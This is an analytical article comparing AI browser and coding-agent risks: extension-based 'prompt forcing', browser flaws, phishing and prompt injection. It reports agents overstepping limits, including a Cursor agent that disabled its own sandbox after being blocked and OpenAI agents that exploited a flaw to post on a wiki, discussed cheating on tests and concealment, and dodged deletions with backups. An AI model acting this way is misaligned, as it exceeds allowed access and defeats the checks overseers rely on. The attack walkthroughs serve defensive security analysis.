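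The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains the design these products share. One part of the AI runs in the browser, where it can see the screen and take actions. The other runs on the company's servers and sends commands to the first part through a trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com. Extensions should not be able to send these commands, but many have permission to change web pages and network traffic. Forever's extension used both permissions to insert its own code into the trusted page and send commands from there.

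In Chrome, the extension could read local files and switch on the camera and microphone, but not control the agent. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, it could control the agent but not read local files. In Comet, it could do both. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* describes a test in which the hijacked Comet agent summarised the last five emails in an account and sent the summary to another address.

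Forever calls this "prompt forcing". The command arrives through the channel reserved for the vendor, so even a model that ignored every instruction on a web page would probably obey it. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) adds that security software may have trouble detecting the attack because the browser's own AI carries it out.

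Forever knew of no real attacks of this kind, and an attacker would first have to get the victim to install the extension. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026 with help from Unit 42, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The findings on the other three products come from Forever's own account, though it says the products' makers paid it rewards.

However, people do install malicious extensions. Zargarov's *AiFrame* describes 30 Chrome extensions, with more than 260,000 users, that posed as AI assistants. They could send the text of any page the user was viewing to an outside server, including pages that required a login. Google's extension store had marked several of them as "Featured".

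TechRadar's *This new malware campaign is stealing chat logs via Chrome extensions* reports on two more malicious extensions, with about 900,000 users in total. Every 30 minutes, they sent the attackers complete ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the address of every open tab. They did not need to hijack an AI agent, so using a browser without one would not have protected users. Nobody has documented actual data theft on this scale through prompt injection.

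### Ordinary software flaws

Many coding assistants now contain a small browser, which the agent uses to preview a web application or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, Forever published a report on flaws in five of them. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that the report is also advertising but finds its technical details well documented.

Help Net Security explains that each company had loosened one of the rules that protect users of an ordinary browser.

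| Product | What a malicious page or file could do | Did it have to fool the model? | Status on 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read other files on the computer | No | Open |
| VS Code | Read other files on the computer | No | Open |
| Claude Desktop | Read other files on the computer | No | Closed |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address | No | Closed |
| Cursor | Run a command on the computer | Yes | Closed |

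The file-reading attack starts with a software project that looks like a dull financial report. A developer asks the assistant to set it up, and the assistant offers a link to a file in the project. One click opens the file, which then searches the rest of the disk. In Forever's test, the file collected and sent out keys and tokens that give access to servers and software accounts.

VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted a local page to its own project folder, but did not restrict background scripts that the page could start. Codex had no such restriction. The attacker relies on the assistant to offer the link, but the assistant is only doing what the developer asked, so training it to resist injected instructions would not fix the folder restriction.

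Copilot had a simpler flaw that let a page set the address the browser displayed, so Forever's fake sign-in form appeared under GitHub's real login address.

Cursor's flaw did involve prompt injection. A page showed the developer a button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer could approve with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, blocked the attempt, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, though nothing on the page had instructed it to. The attack's success depended on the model, and it did not work every time.

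Cursor released a patch three weeks after Forever reported the flaw, and GitHub fixed Copilot before Forever filed a report. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because their products prompt developers to confirm that they trust a project. Gal Weizman, who led the research, replied that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise. If he is right, the prompt mostly shifts the blame to the user.

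Forever demonstrated these flaws on its own machine, and there is no known victim.

### Phishing

In ordinary phishing, a criminal sends a person to a fake website and hopes they will enter a password. Browsers help by blocking pages known to be dangerous. Akamai reported in an analysis of late-2025 products that Atlas stopped only 5.8% of the real malicious pages in its test, and Comet 7%.

Akamai also put Atlas users at nearly 90% greater risk than people using Chrome or Edge. If this means that about 1.9 times as many malicious pages got through, the traditional browsers missed

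94.2% ÷ 1.9 ≈ 50%

of them. Atlas did much worse, but half is still a poor result for Chrome and Edge.

Another AI browser, Dia, did almost as well as Chrome, which Akamai attributes to Dia's use of Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. This suggests that the low scores came from weak conventional protection, which a developer can improve without changing the model. A security vendor ran the test, and the Atlas result is for a discontinued product. The test measured how many pages the browsers blocked, not how many people would have entered a password or how well an agent would have recognised the scam.

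A scammer can also exploit the user's trust in the AI. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes a fake copy of a browser's AI sidebar that tells the user to visit a phishing site or run a harmful command. People may follow these instructions because they are used to relying on the built-in assistant. The real model is not involved, so its resistance to attacks does not protect the user.

Phishing has many known victims, and Akamai's test used pages that were already on the web. The test does not show how many of those victims were using AI browsers.

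### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In May 2026, AI agents began using DseWiki, a German site for programmers, as a message board. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that the agents were supposed to have read-only internet access but found a flaw that let them post. They made more than 15,000 edits; *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) puts the number at up to 18,000.

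The agents discussed how to cheat in tests and conceal what they were doing. When the site's moderator began to delete their pages in alphabetical order, they created backups with names beginning with "ZZZ". For several days they added about 400 pages a day while the moderator removed about 100. The edits stopped on 22 June, but the clean-up continued for another five weeks and took tens of hours in total.

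*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had used the wiki. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, the company disputed an outside researcher's description of the episode as a hacking attempt.

Nobody appears to have told the agents to do this. In Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, Sydney Von Arx, one of the two researchers who discovered the activity, says it is "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted this. But the researchers had only the messages on the wiki, not the agents' reasoning, so the agents' motives are uncertain.

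The case is only indirect evidence about AI browsers. The messages suggest that the agents were working on technical problems like those AI companies use in tests, not on tasks for customers. The case also harmed a website's owner, whereas prompt injection usually threatens the agent's user. The BrowserOS agent that copied private data between sites without being attacked is closer to everyday browsing, but that was an experiment.

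Other cases may never have become public. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* quotes OpenAI admitting that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

### Where prompt injection comes first

| Risk | What the attacker needs | Mistake the user must make | Reach | Repair | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the agent will read | None, beyond using the agent | Potentially every agent that reads the text | Safeguards reduce the success rate, but there is no complete fix | No confirmed loss by an AI browser user |
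| Malicious extension | An extension in the victim's browser | Installing it | Everyone who installs it, about 900,000 in one case | Patches for hijacking flaws; removal of the extension | Stolen conversations and browsing data |
| Ordinary software flaw | A page or file that triggers the flaw | One click, in Forever's file-reading attack | Users of the unpatched product | Usually a patch | None known from Forever's five flaws |
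| Phishing of the user | A fake page and a way to bring people to it | Believing the page | Anyone who receives the link | Blocking and warnings stop some attempts | Many victims, but no separate count for AI browsers |
| Agent exceeding its task | No attacker | None | Many agents may behave the same way | Training and tighter limits | Tens of hours of work for DseWiki's moderator |

Prompt injection and phishing require the least access. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes attacks by Zenity that needed only an ordinary email, calendar invitation or social media post. BragJack first needs a program inside the victim's browser.

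Prompt injection also requires less of the victim than phishing does. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* notes that the victims in Zenity's demonstrations never clicked anything, although some had to ask their agent to handle the malicious message. A careful person can decline a suspicious extension or refuse to type a password, but asking an agent to read the inbox is a normal way to use an AI browser. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* reports that confirmation requests did not reliably stop all of Zenity's attacks.

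Reach is harder to judge. Claude in Chrome alone has had more than seven million downloads, according to aicentral's *open sesame*, so a payload that worked on it could in theory affect a great many people. But extensions have the greater demonstrated reach, because no known prompt injection has come close to the 900,000 users of the two extensions that stole conversations.

Prompt injection is harder to fix than a typical software flaw. According to SC Media, Google patched everything Zenity had reported in Chrome, while the other four companies said they could not reproduce some of the attacks, already knew about them or did not think them worth fixing. Even Google's patches blocked only specific attack routes.

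Phishing and malicious extensions have no complete fix either. Zargarov found that when Google removes one fake assistant from its store, others remain available or soon return under new names. A company can limit which extensions its staff install, but a browser agent cannot avoid untrusted content.

Prompt injection does not come first in documented losses, which fits its low place in OWASP's incident record.

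### Where the risks overlap

Many attacks fit more than one category. LoginTrap, for example, is both phishing and prompt injection. In the attack on Cursor, the agent followed instructions in hidden text and also disabled its own sandbox, which the text did not require.

An ordinary web flaw can also deliver an injected instruction. Akamai describes an attack on Atlas that used cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. The request planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that the model could act on later. Trail of Bits compares its own attacks on agentic browsers to cross-site request forgery and cross-site scripting, and blames weak isolation for all of them. Someone counting incidents could reasonably classify such attacks as either prompt injection or software flaws.

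The same protection can therefore help against several risks. Zenity used Comet's access to local files to take over a computer with a calendar invitation, and Forever's extension used it to read the user's files. If an agent has no access to local files, an attacker can't use the agent to read them, whether through an injected instruction or a hijacked command channel.
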